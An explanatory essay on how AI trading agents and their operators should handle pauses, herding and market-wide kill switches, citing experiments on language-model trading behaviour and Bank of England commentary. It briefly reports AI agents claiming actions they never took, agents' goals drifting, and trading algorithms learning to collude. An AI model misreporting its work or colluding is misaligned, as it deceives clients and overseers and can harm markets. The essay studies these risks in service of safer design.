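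The SEC (2023) abolished the gates in July of that year. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is trivial. Investors can still leave, but they pay the costs they cause. Investors had also seemed to fear gates more than fees, which is another reason for an agent to tell a client what a sale will cost and then let it go ahead.

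### What carries over to a pause of a few hours

A trading agent's clients usually don't share a pool of money as bank depositors do. If one sells, the others still own as many shares as before. Being first matters only if the operator releases queued orders one by one instead of giving everyone the same average price.

A two-hour pause is also far less frightening than a gate on fund withdrawals. A company that can't reach its cash for ten business days may be unable to pay its staff, while few households would miss a payment because of a two-hour delay. In 2020, households also started withdrawing from prime funds a week later than institutions did, and they took out about 11% of the money in retail prime funds over the last three weeks of March.

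The trigger for a pause also affects whether users panic. Each withdrawal from a money market fund could use up liquid assets and bring the gate closer, so investors had reason to fear one another's withdrawals. One household's sale hardly affects the bid-ask spread of a large fund, so a pause based on spreads creates much less of this fear. But suppose an operator stopped all sales once its clients had sold $10 million in a day, and its app displayed the running total. When the total reached $9 million, anyone thinking of selling would hurry to do so before the pause.

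A short pause that clients can't trigger themselves will therefore probably cause little rushing, although the magnet effect may still lead a few people to sell early. The operator can publish the rule but should not display a live countdown to a stop. Li and colleagues point out that transparency alone did not cause the run, since investors ignored the other published figure, but they think publishing the weekly figure daily may have strengthened the rush.

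### Clients who delegate rarely react

Many people who hand over their investment decisions do nothing when markets fall. The manager of a target-date fund chooses the mix of shares and bonds and makes it more cautious as the saver's retirement approaches. In the first quarter of 2020, 2.1% of savers in these funds changed their portfolios, compared with 16.6% of those who managed their own.

These figures don't show that delegating keeps people calm, because people who prefer not to think about their investments are more likely to delegate, and many savers are in target-date funds because their employer chose them as the default. Some of the changes may also have been purchases. Most importantly, these savers had not learned that somebody was holding their orders, so the comparison suggests how many clients might react to a falling market, but not how many would react to notice of a pause.

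Clients of robo-advisers have behaved similarly. Logins jumped at Betterment and Wealthfront after the crash of August 2015, but fewer than 1% of Wealthfront's clients chose a more cautious portfolio, according to InvestmentNews' *For robo-advisers, the next bear market will be a big test* (2016). Wealthfront told American Banker that only about a third of its clients had logged in during the crash.

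Betterment had tried contacting clients during market falls. Dan Egan, its director of behavioural finance, told InvestmentNews that this "didn't work" because clients were usually more worried about something else, such as an upcoming presentation. The firm decided it was better to show messages when people logged in. Egan said this less than three months before the Brexit pause, and that decision may help explain why retail clients got no message that morning. But he gave no figures, and the messages seem to have been meant to reassure people about the market, whereas a client whose sale is on hold has a much better reason to want an email.

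### What experiments show about notices

There seems to be no published experiment on how users respond to notices that their agent has paused or that trading has halted. The nearest evidence, from other delays and failures, gives only rough guidance.

Uber's data showed that riders who arrived more than five minutes late went on to spend 5% to 10% less with the company than they otherwise would have, according to Quartz's *Economists figured out the best way for Uber to say sorry*. In the largest experiment, *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) tested different apologies on 1.5 million riders after late trips. The best apologies came with a coupon for a future trip, but some did more harm than no apology, particularly when riders received them repeatedly. An operator should therefore avoid apologising in every update, and should refund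 clients when its own fault has cost them money. The experiment is a better guide to what to send after a pause than during one, because a late ride is over by the time the apology arrives, while a client in the middle of a pause still has decisions to make.

*Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments* (Ansari, Debo and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on telling patients how long they would wait. According to Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments*, patients were most satisfied when the estimate was moderately too long, at the 70th percentile, which means about seven in ten waits are shorter. It would be wrong for an agent to exaggerate the wait, because a client may use the estimate to decide whether to sell a similar fund elsewhere. The operator can be both cautious and honest by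 giving the odds, for example "seven in ten of our past pauses ended within 75 minutes". If the agent has paused only twice before, the operator should give no estimate and promise only the time of the next update, which the operator controls.

People who use AI agents for work also dislike not knowing how long they will have to wait. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. One said that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Some watched the agent and felt they were wasting time, while others turned to something else and lost their concentration. They wanted help during the wait to be easy to ignore, and disliked the idea of pop-ups. In a later test, the researchers gave 16 people a side panel that explained the agent's decisions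 and suggested ideas to explore. The panel helped them stay focused on their task but increased their mental workload. A longer explanation in a pause notice could also increase mental workload. The dislike of pop-ups probably matters less for pause notices, since a client who needs the money from a sale tomorrow would rather be interrupted.

Recipients also have to believe a notice. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) found that 316 of 460 website owners asked about a message they had received from a stranger considered it trustworthy. Owners cited being able to verify the message as a reason to trust it in 119 of 377 responses, and the absence of a threat or demand for money in 76. Pause notices need this kind of trust because criminals also send messages about frozen accounts. A client should be able to find the same text in the app, and the notice should never ask for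 a password or a payment.

A trading agent that pauses should tell its user, because a silent pause would look much like an agent that is stuck. *Babysitting AI Agents* collected 6,623 descriptions of failures from Reddit posts, and the most common complaint, at 15%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. In another 10%, the agent had reported actions it never took. Ordinary software should fill in the pause notice from the broker's records, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The study left out outages, and its posts can't show how common each failure is.

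People also differ in how much they want to hear. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that agents should ask for less routine input but explain more about their actions and uncertainty, and let users choose which explanations they see. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that operates apps for blind and low-vision people and pauses when they have a choice to make. Its users disagreed about which steps needed a pause. An operator could let clients turn off notices about routine trades, but it should always tell them about a delay to something they asked for.

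### The case for silence

Silence has some advantages. Most clients who delegate have no plan to trade on a given morning, and a message could worry them about a delay that doesn't affect them. A short pause may also end before they read the message. In 2016 the brief email to advisers caused an "initial uproar" in Michael Kitces's network, according to American Banker, while Betterment reported only a small increase in questions to its support staff. Diamond's newspaper story shows how a public message can start a rush even among people who see no danger themselves.

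But silence works only while nobody finds out, and the press soon reported Betterment's pause in 2016. Once clients know that a service doesn't announce its pauses, they may suspect one whenever an order is slow. If the service always announces them, clients who see no notice can assume that trading hasn't been paused.

Silence also harms the clients who most need to know, such as a house buyer with a payment due tomorrow. If a rush has already begun, stopping it takes a public statement, because private reassurance may not be enough. Diamond explains that a bank has to convince all its depositors that the run will end and make sure each knows the others are convinced.

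The operator should tell every client whose order, payment or withdrawal it is delaying. For routine trades the agent chose itself, a message in the app is enough if the pause is short. A daily delay that clients already know about, such as Betterment's wait after the market opens, needs no notice.

### From sign-up to the final report

Clients should learn the rule when they sign up, while nobody is in a hurry to sell. The operator can explain what starts a pause, how long one can last, what continues during it, and how often pauses have happened. It should also ask about deadlines and let the client choose how to receive urgent messages. Joel Bruckenstein, who runs a conference on technology for financial advisers, told American Banker in 2016 that Betterment should have explained this type of decision to advisers and retail clients beforehand.

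When a pause begins, all affected clients should get the notice at the same time, whether they are professionals or ordinary savers. Everyone else can see it on logging in, and again before placing an order that the pause would delay. For a pause in automatic rebalancing, the notice might read:

> At 9:50 a.m. we paused our automatic trades in your bond fund. Selling $10,000 of it now costs about $25 instead of the usual $2. Your investments and cash are still in your account. You can still sell, withdraw money and receive scheduled payments. We will update you by 10:30 a.m., even if nothing has changed. You can speak to a person by calling the number on the app's Help page.

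The sentence about selling and withdrawing probably does the most to prevent a rush, because it tells clients that they are not locked in. It has to be true, so if the operator is also holding a sell order the client placed, the notice should name that order and explain how to cancel it. The notice gives the cost in dollars because few clients know what a 50-cent spread means. It doesn't tell clients to stay calm, since they may have good reasons to sell, or predict that the market will recover, since the operator doesn't know that. It also sends people to the app for the telephone number, because a criminal could send a copy of the notice with a false number.

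If the operator doesn't know what caused an outage, it should say so and not call the outage a protective pause. It also needs a way to reach users that doesn't depend on the broken system, such as text messages or a separate status page.

The operator should send updates when it promised to. At 10:30 it might report that the spread has fallen from 50 cents to 30, that automatic trades will resume once the spread stays below eight cents, and that the next update will come by 11:15. A countdown to reopening is less dangerous than a countdown to a stop, because nobody has to rush to get out before it ends. If the operator has held clients' own orders, it should warn them perhaps 15 minutes before sending the orders, so that clients can change or cancel them.

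Afterwards, each client whose order waited should get a report of what the delay cost or saved. Suppose a client asked to sell 100 shares of a fund at 10:00, and the operator sold them at 11:45:

| | At 10:00 | At 11:45 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the bid and ask prices | $100.00 | $99.60 |
| Bid-ask spread | 50 cents | 4 cents |
| Price the client would have received, or did receive | $99.75 | $99.58 |

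The narrower spread saved the client $23, but the fall in the market cost $40, so the pause left the client $17 worse off. The operator should report both figures, because the $23 alone would make the pause look like a success. It should also publish the totals for every pause, including the ones that cost clients money. After a dozen or so pauses, clients could start to judge whether the savings on spreads are worth the wait.

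## When many agents stop or sell at once

A report on what a pause cost or saved a client leaves out its effect on the people who wanted to trade with her. If her agent stops buying, sellers have one fewer buyer. The loss of one household's orders hardly matters, but a service may have hundreds of thousands of clients, and its software applies the same rule to all of them at once.

In the earlier example of a portfolio with 60% shares and 40% bonds, the software rebalances once shares have fallen by about 11.6%, buying shares worth about 2.8% of the original portfolio. A service with $65 billion in such portfolios, roughly what Betterment manages, would need to buy about $1.8 billion of shares. The real figure would be smaller, because clients' portfolios would not all reach that point on the same day. If the service pauses because spreads are wide, each client saves a few dollars, but a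 falling market loses up to $1.8 billion of purchases.

### Ten buyers and one threshold

Suppose ten agents, each run by a different trading firm, supply liquidity in a fund that trades at $100. Investors are selling in blocks of 1,000 shares, which the agents split among themselves. Each block lowers the price by $10 divided by the number of agents still buying, so by $1 with ten agents and $2 with five. To limit its firm's losses, each agent pauses when the price falls to its threshold.

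In one version of this market, all ten agents pause at $95. In the other, their thresholds run from $99.50 down to $90.50 in steps of $1, so the average is still $95.

| Block sold | Same threshold: price | Agents left | Spread-out thresholds: price | Agents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $99.00 | 10 | $99.00 | 9 |
| 2nd | $98.00 | 10 | $97.89 | 8 |
| 3rd | $97.00 | 10 | $96.64 | 7 |
| 4th | $96.00 | 10 | $95.21 | 5 |
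| 5th | $95.00 | 0 | $93.21 | 3 |
| 6th | No buyers | 0 | $89.88 | 0 |

When all the agents have the same threshold, the market looks healthy until the fifth block and then has no buyers. Spreading out the thresholds makes the decline gradual, which gives other buyers time to notice that the fund has become cheap. But the market can absorb only one more block, and prices are lower until then, because each agent that leaves makes the next fall steeper and brings the next threshold closer.

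Spread-out thresholds protect much better against a false alarm. If all ten agents use one price feed and it wrongly shows $94, agents with the same threshold all stop, even though nobody has sold anything. With spread-out thresholds, six stop and four keep buying. The next block then lowers the price to $97.50, which is bad but far better than having no buyers.

No agent in this example is making a mistake. If one stayed after the other nine left, it would have to buy the whole next block while the price fell by $10. Its owner would reasonably want it to stop too, as many trading firms stopped on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

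### Funds that have to sell together

Simultaneous selling can happen without artificial intelligence. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) gives two examples from autumn 2026. When shares in AI companies fell sharply after the American midterm elections, some hedge funds that had borrowed to invest sold shares to reduce their debts, which made the fall worse. In South Korea, leveraged exchange-traded funds had a similar effect.

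A leveraged fund promises investors a multiple of the market's daily return. Suppose investors have put $100 million into a fund that promises twice the return, so it holds $200 million of shares or similar contracts. If the market drops 5%, the fund loses $10 million. It now has $90 million of investors' money and should hold $180 million of shares. It holds $190 million, so it must sell $10 million. Every fund with the same promise has to sell on the same day, in proportion to its size.

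Pausing these funds would remove sellers, while pausing the household portfolios would remove buyers. A rule requiring all automated traders to stop in a falling market would do both, and its effect on prices would depend on which group was larger.

The committee found limited spillovers to other markets in both cases. The cases are therefore better evidence that identical rules can deepen a fall than that such rules can bring down the financial system.

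### Do language models follow the crowd?

A language model has no fixed rule about when to sell, so agents built on one might act less alike than leveraged funds do. But they might also copy one another, as people often do in a panic. To test this, the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London.

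Eight traders take turns buying or selling an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Its price starts at 50. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and gets a private signal, good or bad news about the asset, that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, each trader decides what to do in either case. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the signal.

In the simpler version, the price fully reflects each trade. One purchase raises it to 70. A trader who then gets a bad signal should estimate the value at 50 and sell, while one who gets a good signal should estimate it at about 84 and buy. Traders gain nothing by copying the first buyer because the price already reflects what that buyer knew.

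The other version makes copying sensible. The traders' instructions give only a 15% chance that there is any news, and without news the asset is worth 50. The price therefore rises only to about 58 after two purchases. But a trader with a signal knows that there is news, and can take the two purchases as strong evidence that it is good. Even with a bad signal, the trader should estimate the value at about 69 and buy.

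Hansen and Lee gave both versions to four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Averaged over the four, the models followed their own signals 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They traded one way regardless of their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for people. When the models did so, they usually traded against the crowd.

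The agents relied on their own signals even when copying others would have been more profitable. After Hansen and Lee told them when copying was more profitable, they copied more often but remained reluctant. A financial firm would probably give its agents such instructions, so agents in real use may copy one another more than those in the basic experiment.

The experiment is reassuring about imitation but not about simultaneous selling, because each trader gets a separate signal. Suppose the asset is worth 100, so selling is a mistake, and ten agents all follow signals that are wrong 30% of the time. If the signals are independent, about three agents will sell, and the chance that eight or more sell is about one in 630. If all ten agents rely on the same news report, there is a 30% chance that they all sell. They would look as if they were copying one another, even though they weren't. Hansen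 and Lee deliberately left this kind of similarity out of their study.

One of their other tests suggests that models can make the same mistake. The results hardly changed when green meant good news and red meant bad, but the models gave very few rational answers when the colours were reversed. They had presumably learned the usual meaning of the colours from human writing, and the instructions didn't override it. A misleading headline might fool many agents in the same way.

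The models also differed from one another. Claude 3.7 and Llama 3 nearly always followed both signals in the simpler version, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro often traded on one signal and did nothing on the other. Only Nova Pro sometimes refused to trade regardless of the signal. A market whose agents use several models might therefore be less likely to stop all at once. However, these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may differ less.

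### A run on a simulated fund

In the Federal Reserve experiment, traders act one at a time, so nobody can lose by being last. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies investors in a mutual fund, who can lose that way. They choose whether to redeem, meaning to take their money out, before the fund's investment matures. Each redemption makes staying less attractive, much as early withdrawals do in Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank run.

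The study compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. These programs keep a score for each choice, adjust it after every result and mostly pick the choice with the higher score. Both kinds of investor redeemed when the fund's investment was weak and stayed when it was strong. When the investment is between these extremes, the best choice depends on what everyone else does, so either a complete run or no run can be stable.

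In that middle range, the Q-learning investors settled on a sharp cut-off, all redeeming below it and all staying above it. The language models, even with identical instructions, made different predictions about what the others would do, so some redeemed and others stayed. This makes a complete run less likely, but the fund's manager can't predict how much cash to keep.

When Anand and colleagues added a risk that the investment might default, the Q-learning investors redeemed too often, even when staying was better on average. Suppose redeeming pays $1.00, while staying pays $1.20 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of $1.08. If the program's score for staying starts at that average and moves a tenth of the way toward each new result, a single default lowers it to about $0.97. The program then switches to redeeming, and the score can't recover unless the program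 tries staying again. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect". The language models reasoned about the average return instead, and the default risk hardly affected them.

When each language model received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the investment, the models agreed more closely on when to redeem. The Q-learning investors agreed less, and some of them kept redeeming.

### How the two experiments fit together

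Private signals helped keep language models' decisions varied in one study but made them more alike in the other. In the American experiment, the price and a trader's signal usually point to one right answer, and the signals differ from trader to trader. In the European experiment, investors who all know the true state of the fund still have to guess what the others will do, with nothing to base the guess on. A private signal gives them a basis, so they end up with similar cut-offs. In both experiments, the models reasoned from the information they had and showed little tendency to follow the crowd.

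A market full of such agents might still not be calm. In the simulated crash described earlier, language-model agents deepened the fall. In that simulation, unlike in the American experiment, many agents could sell into the same falling market.

The most useful finding for stopping is that language models given identical instructions did not act identically. Operators are still right to follow the usual safety advice and put limits in ordinary software outside the model. But that software stops every agent at exactly the same reading, so the safety controls may be more alike than the agents they control.

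Central banks have begun to test agents in more market-like settings. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026 that it was working with other countries on how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding. The Bank rejected the committee's criticism of a "wait-and-see" approach.

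The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, announced one such test on 4 June in *Project Logos* (2026). It is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, where language models will manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to limits over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Bank of England was still using the project to study these questions in late November.

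The most valuable study would compare agents that share a model, agents that share only their data, and agents that share only a stopping rule. If the shared rule matters most, buying models from different companies won't solve the problem.

### Proposals for a market-wide stop

On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of a market-wide stop for AI trading. She warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in stressed markets, especially if their goals had drifted from the original ones. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

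Breeden said simulations could explore whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, and whether developers could build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. They could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown". She did not propose a rule.

In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave his personal views on how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. He warned that software might learn to profit by making a shock worse, as Milliken (2024) reported in *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Hall wanted trading algorithms to have internal limits and human oversight, including a kill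 switch, and wanted the trading manager to answer for any harm.

In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, although herding was a possible risk (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech dated 11 November 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches*). The next day Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

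Collusion differs from herding in that agents coordinate to make unusually large profits rather than merely copy one another. Hansen and Lee cite simulations in which trading algorithms learned to collude. A kill switch triggered by falling prices probably wouldn't stop this, because collusion can continue in a calm market.

There is still time to choose a design. In a survey published by the Bank and the FCA in October 2026, 46% of respondents to the full questionnaire used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter. The Financial Policy Committee thought the most important financial functions made limited use of agents, and it wanted safeguards to grow with agents' authority.

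### Which orders would the switch stop?

An exchange can't block orders from AI agents unless it can identify them. European trading firms already have to know the algorithm responsible for each order, but an exchange can't tell from that whether the algorithm is a language model or a simple rule. Even the firm can't always tell whether an order should count as an agent's. A client may ask a chatbot what to do and then type the order himself, or a person may approve 400 of an agent's orders a day by habit.

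Operators would also have a reason to avoid having their systems labelled as agents. If an exchange can stop an agent's orders but not a person's, a firm can pay somebody to click "confirm" on the agent's orders. A broader definition of "agent" would make this less effective, but if it covered all automated orders, a halt would stop most of the market.

Breeden's question concerned faulty models, so the exchange would also need to know which model and version had produced each order. Business Quarter notes that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Identifying the system on every order seems worthwhile even without a kill switch. Investigators could reconstruct the 2010 crash only because they had records of individual orders, and after another crash they will want to know whether the sellers shared a model.

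Business Quarter reports that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent works as intended. A switch that shuts off faulty models would do nothing in a crash that faulty models didn't cause. Stopping the agents would also do little good if they were selling in response to real news, just as a circuit breaker mostly delays a fall that real news has caused.

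### Who would decide?

Finding a fault can take longer than a crash lasts. Knight Capital's staff could not diagnose their own router in 45 minutes, though it was the only system they had to check. An official would have to decide within minutes whether agents from dozens of firms were malfunctioning or reacting sensibly to bad news. The process Hall described in October 2025 is much slower and suits a risk that builds up over months, because the Bank would tend to take its concerns to the firms first and then to regulators.

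An exchange could let a rule decide when to halt trading, but then it would not need to know whether AI was involved. The S&P 500 circuit breaker, for example, halts trading for everyone after a 7% fall, whatever the cause. The case for a separate switch for AI agents is strongest when someone has already identified the fault, such as an update that makes every copy of an agent sell.

In that case the company that runs the model might act fastest, since it could withdraw the update everywhere at once. But it would be a poor judge of markets, and its customers may also use the model to pay wages and answer telephones. The Financial Policy Committee noted that recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft showed how trouble at one provider can disrupt many firms. Switching off a widely used model would have much the same effect, a danger that members of the British AI consortium raised about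 kill switches in general. A provider could limit the damage by blocking the faulty version and leaving the previous one available.

National borders add another difficulty because a British exchange can refuse orders sent to it but can't stop the same agents from selling in New York. In 2010, when one exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble's shares, orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers.

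### What a forced stop does to liquidity

Even with perfect labels and a quick decision, the stop could make the market worse. Suppose investors want to sell 10,000 shares of a fund in the next minute and others want to buy only 8,000, so the market is 2,000 buyers' shares short. The table shows two possible roles for AI agents:

| | AI agents mostly selling | AI agents mostly buying |
|---|---|---|
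| Sales from AI agents | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Purchases by AI agents | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sales left after a stop | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Purchases left after a stop | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Shortage after a stop | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The stop halves the shortage in one case and doubles it in the other. Whoever uses the switch therefore has to know whether the agents are buying or selling at that moment, and this can change within seconds.

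South Korea's sidecar avoids part of the problem by blocking program trades only in the direction of the market's move. In the second column, blocking the agents' 3,000 sales and keeping their 5,000 purchases would leave more buyers than sellers. But a client whose agent was selling for her would be locked in while her neighbour could still sell by hand. Anyone who expected this would tell the agent to sell early, so the switch could produce its own magnet effect.

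A full market halt is fairer, because nobody can sell ahead of anyone else, and it's easier to carry out. The sensible order is probably to require each firm to be able to stop its own agents, keep the existing circuit breakers for everyone, and add a switch for a particular model only if exchanges can reliably identify that model's orders.

### Keeping agents from stopping together

Varying the thresholds is the easiest remedy. An operator that would otherwise pause every client's rebalancing when spreads reach five times normal could give each client a threshold between four and six times normal. This does a client little harm if the best threshold is uncertain anyway. But the operator may then treat two clients with the same portfolio differently on the same morning, so it should assign the thresholds at random and explain this at sign-up.

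Varying thresholds between four and six times the normal spread doesn't help if the spread jumps straight to ten times normal, or if every agent loses the same price feed, so operators should vary their data sources as well. They should also vary restart times, because thousands of agents that all wait for ten calm minutes will return at the same time.

A staged reduction keeps some trading going for longer. In the example of the ten buyers, suppose each agent halves its purchases at $95 and stops only at $90. Each block sold after the price reaches $95 then lowers it by another $2, whereas with a full stop at $95 the block would find no buyers. The market can absorb eight blocks before everyone stops, instead of five. The owners take more risk because they buy three more blocks at falling prices, and they gain if the price recovers but lose if it doesn't.

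A household's agent can use the same approach at almost no cost by sending half of a routine order and holding the rest. It should not keep buying just to steady the market, because its operator owes a duty to the client and the agent would be spending her savings mostly for the benefit of strangers. Building public policy objectives into every agent's goals has the same weakness. Such objectives make more sense for large trading firms, whose own orders can move prices.

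The remaining option is to require some agents to keep trading. Market makers are the obvious candidates, but a duty to quote a price does little unless it also sets a maximum spread and a minimum size. In 2010 market makers met their duty with one-cent bids that they never expected anyone to accept. A duty with those limits costs market makers money. If a firm must buy 1,000 shares at $95 and the price falls to $90, it loses $5,000. If that happens twice a year, it must earn two cents a share on 500,000 other shares to break even. An exchange that wants market makers to accept this duty will have to compensate them, for instance with lower fees.

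The duty to trade also needs an end point. On 24 August 2015, it would have conflicted directly with the automatic risk limits that cut off firms the market needed. Removing those limits would risk another failure like Knight Capital's. A better rule would require a firm to reduce its order sizes in steps as it nears a limit, and to have someone available who can raise the limit quickly after checking that the prices are real.
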